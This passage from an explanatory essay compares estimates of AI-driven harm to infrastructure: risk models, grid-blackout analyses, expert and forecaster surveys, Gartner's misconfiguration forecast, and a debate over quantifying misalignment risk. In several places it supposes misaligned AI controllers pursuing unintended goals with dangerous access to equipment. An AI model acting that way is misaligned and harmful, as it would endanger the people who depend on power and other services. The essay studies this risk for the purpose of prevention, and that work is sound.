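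For the ransomware scenario, which had both human and LLM estimates, the human estimates of how much AI would raise total risk were much higher, in some cases over ten times as high. The infrastructure estimates may therefore be too low. They are also out of date, since the best AI in the model could solve only about 55 percent of one problem set and 12.5 percent of the other.

Murray and colleagues left out how defenders might respond, which could make the estimates too high, and did not model rare extreme losses separately, which could make them too low. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they used expert judgment because historical data are scarce. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this approach, suspected that asking experts directly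 about the final outcome would work better than asking about each step. Nobody can test that until there are real outcomes to compare with both kinds of estimate.

An estimate can also start from the damage and work backward. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that causing $100 billion in economic damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The main obstacle would be coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks considerably easier. The summary of the analysis gives no probability for either attack, but it identifies what an estimate would have to account for.

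GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that at least one self-spreading program would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking skills widely available. The increase is an estimate of how much AI could add to the risk from misuse, and the damage need not involve infrastructure.

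*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario that helps insurers estimate how much they might have to pay. In it, hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid* puts the economic losses at up to a trillion dollars. That is ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people, so estimates of a blackout's severity depend heavily on its assumed length and on which losses the analyst includes. The scenario predates today's AI and covers misuse only in the sense that the attack is deliberate.

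In a later scenario about an attack on payment systems, Lloyd's puts the probability over the next five years at 3.32 percent for a major attack, 0.50 percent for a severe one and 0.12 percent for an extreme one. Lloyd's also describes these as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events. The two descriptions don't match, because a 1-in-30-year event has about a 16 percent chance of happening within five years. The percentages look like yearly figures, and spreading them over five years would understate the yearly risk about fivefold. Lloyd's acknowledges in *Economic impact* that such attacks are difficult to model because they have relatively few precedents.

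### Surveys and forecasts

Several groups have asked people for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, so that participants could revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions. The other two estimates in the table come from online forecasting communities, one answering RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) and the other Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*.

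| Source and survey date | Event | Method | Estimate | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 | Mean of experts | 21%; 12% with pragmatic mitigations | Misuse |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 | Mean of experts | About 17%; 9% with pragmatic mitigations | Misalignment |
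| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median of each group | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | All |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025–July 2026 | State-linked attack using AI disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country by July 1, 2026 | 67 forecasters | 4% at the close; did not happen | Misuse by states |
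| Metaculus, undated | AI malfunction causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 136 forecasters | 80% | Accident, perhaps misalignment |

Saeri and colleagues' examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm. Their weapons category includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21 percent is not an estimate for attacks on infrastructure. They also asked about "dangerous capabilities", which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or failure, and got an estimate of 21.5 percent. Adding that to the other two figures would count some catastrophes twice.

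The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are introduced. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask the experts about it and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent, that chance would be 85 percent or more.

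The two expert surveys are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute experts thought that if a harmful event of the kind in the table ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. Multiplying that by 62 percent gives roughly 16 percent for all pathways together, at a threshold of only 50 deaths. The other panel gave 21 percent by 2030 for weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths and the same $100 billion in losses. Part of the gap may come from counting intangible harm, or from using means, which a few very high answers can pull up. But quoting only one of these surveys would give a false impression of what experts believe.

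Forecasters in the second survey most often expected the harmful event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, but the published summary does not give separate probabilities for the two.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative question is the most precise of the group. It specifies which countries count, who must attribute the attack to a state, and what disruption is enough, such as an outage of at least two hours. But it excludes criminals and hacktivists, so it leaves out much of the misuse pathway. The 4 percent is the crowd's last forecast before the deadline, when there was hardly any time left for an attack, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an attack over six months.

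### Gartner's forecast for 2028

On February 12, 2026, the research and consulting company Gartner published a much bolder forecast about accidents. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The forecast applies to AI in "cyber physical systems", a term that covers OT, robots, drones and other technology that interacts with the physical world.

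Gartner's forecast is about an accident. Its analyst Wam Voster describes the cause as "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", which rules out both an attacker and an AI pursuing an unintended goal. The forecast is therefore no evidence about AI-enabled hacking or rogue agents, though writers could easily cite its headline in articles about either.

The rest of the forecast is much vaguer. "Will" suggests certainty, but the press release gives no probability. It sets no minimum for the length of the shutdown, the number of people affected or the damage, so either a regional blackout or one water plant closing for an afternoon might count. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The release cites no past incidents, survey or model as the basis for the forecast, and refers Gartner clients to a longer report.

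The release's main example is a predictive model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The release states that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. That may be true of forecasting tools that inform operators. But the model could cause such an outage only if it had authority to disconnect customers, or if staff acted on its error without checking.

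The forecast could still come true, especially on a loose reading, because the G20 countries have so much infrastructure and are adding AI to it. Gartner's advice to give operators a secure override and to test changes on a simulation of the system is sensible at almost any probability. But a utility can't calculate its risk from a forecast that says only that a failure "will" happen. It would need a statement such as "a 30 percent chance that, before January 1, 2029, an AI configuration error will cut off at least 100,000 people for two hours", along with the reasons for that estimate.

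### Whether to put a number on misalignment

Gartner could give a better estimate by studying past configuration errors. There are no comparable records of misaligned AI controllers, so some people think any probability for misalignment is too speculative to use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued a version of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents involving similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. They see no similar past events and no reliable theory for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can only offer their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

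Estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

A good track record doesn't settle who is right, because accuracy on common events is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. The second forecaster could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

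This argument is weaker for a local blackout than for extinction. Blackouts leave survivors and records, so estimates could improve within a few years after utilities give AI agents control of equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor also aim their argument at governments, which have to justify the burdens they impose on people, but accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A utility falls between these two cases, since its customers usually pay for its safeguards and can't easily switch providers.

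Defenders of forecasting reply that people judge these probabilities whether or not they write them down. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Metaculus depends on such forecasts, so its staff have an interest in defending them, but the claim that people make unwritten judgments is easy to check.

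Suppose a safeguard that works only against misalignment costs $200,000 a year and would prevent an outage costing $50 million. Based on expected costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of that outage is above 0.4 percent. A manager who calls the probability unknowable and doesn't buy the safeguard makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 0.4 percent, but the manager's choice is harder to criticize because it comes without a number.

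Skeptics are right that a written number can seem more reliable than it is. In a budget table, the hypothetical utility's 0.5 percent estimate for misalignment looks as reliable as its 5 percent estimate for accidents, but only the accident estimate could be based on logs. A manager might reasonably avoid the problem by spending the money on protection that works against every pathway.

It is probably best to publish the range and the break-even point together. The utility's break-even point of 0.4 percent falls well inside its range of 0.03 to 8 percent, so it can't use the estimate to justify buying or rejecting the safeguard. Publishing the estimate still lets critics challenge a particular input, such as the 20 percent chance of an unintended goal, which is also the reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing uncertain figures. Some conclusions also hold across the whole range. For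 example, if the utility cuts the chance that a misaligned controller has dangerous access from 50 to 5 percent and the other three inputs stay the same, its risk falls tenfold, even if those inputs are wrong.
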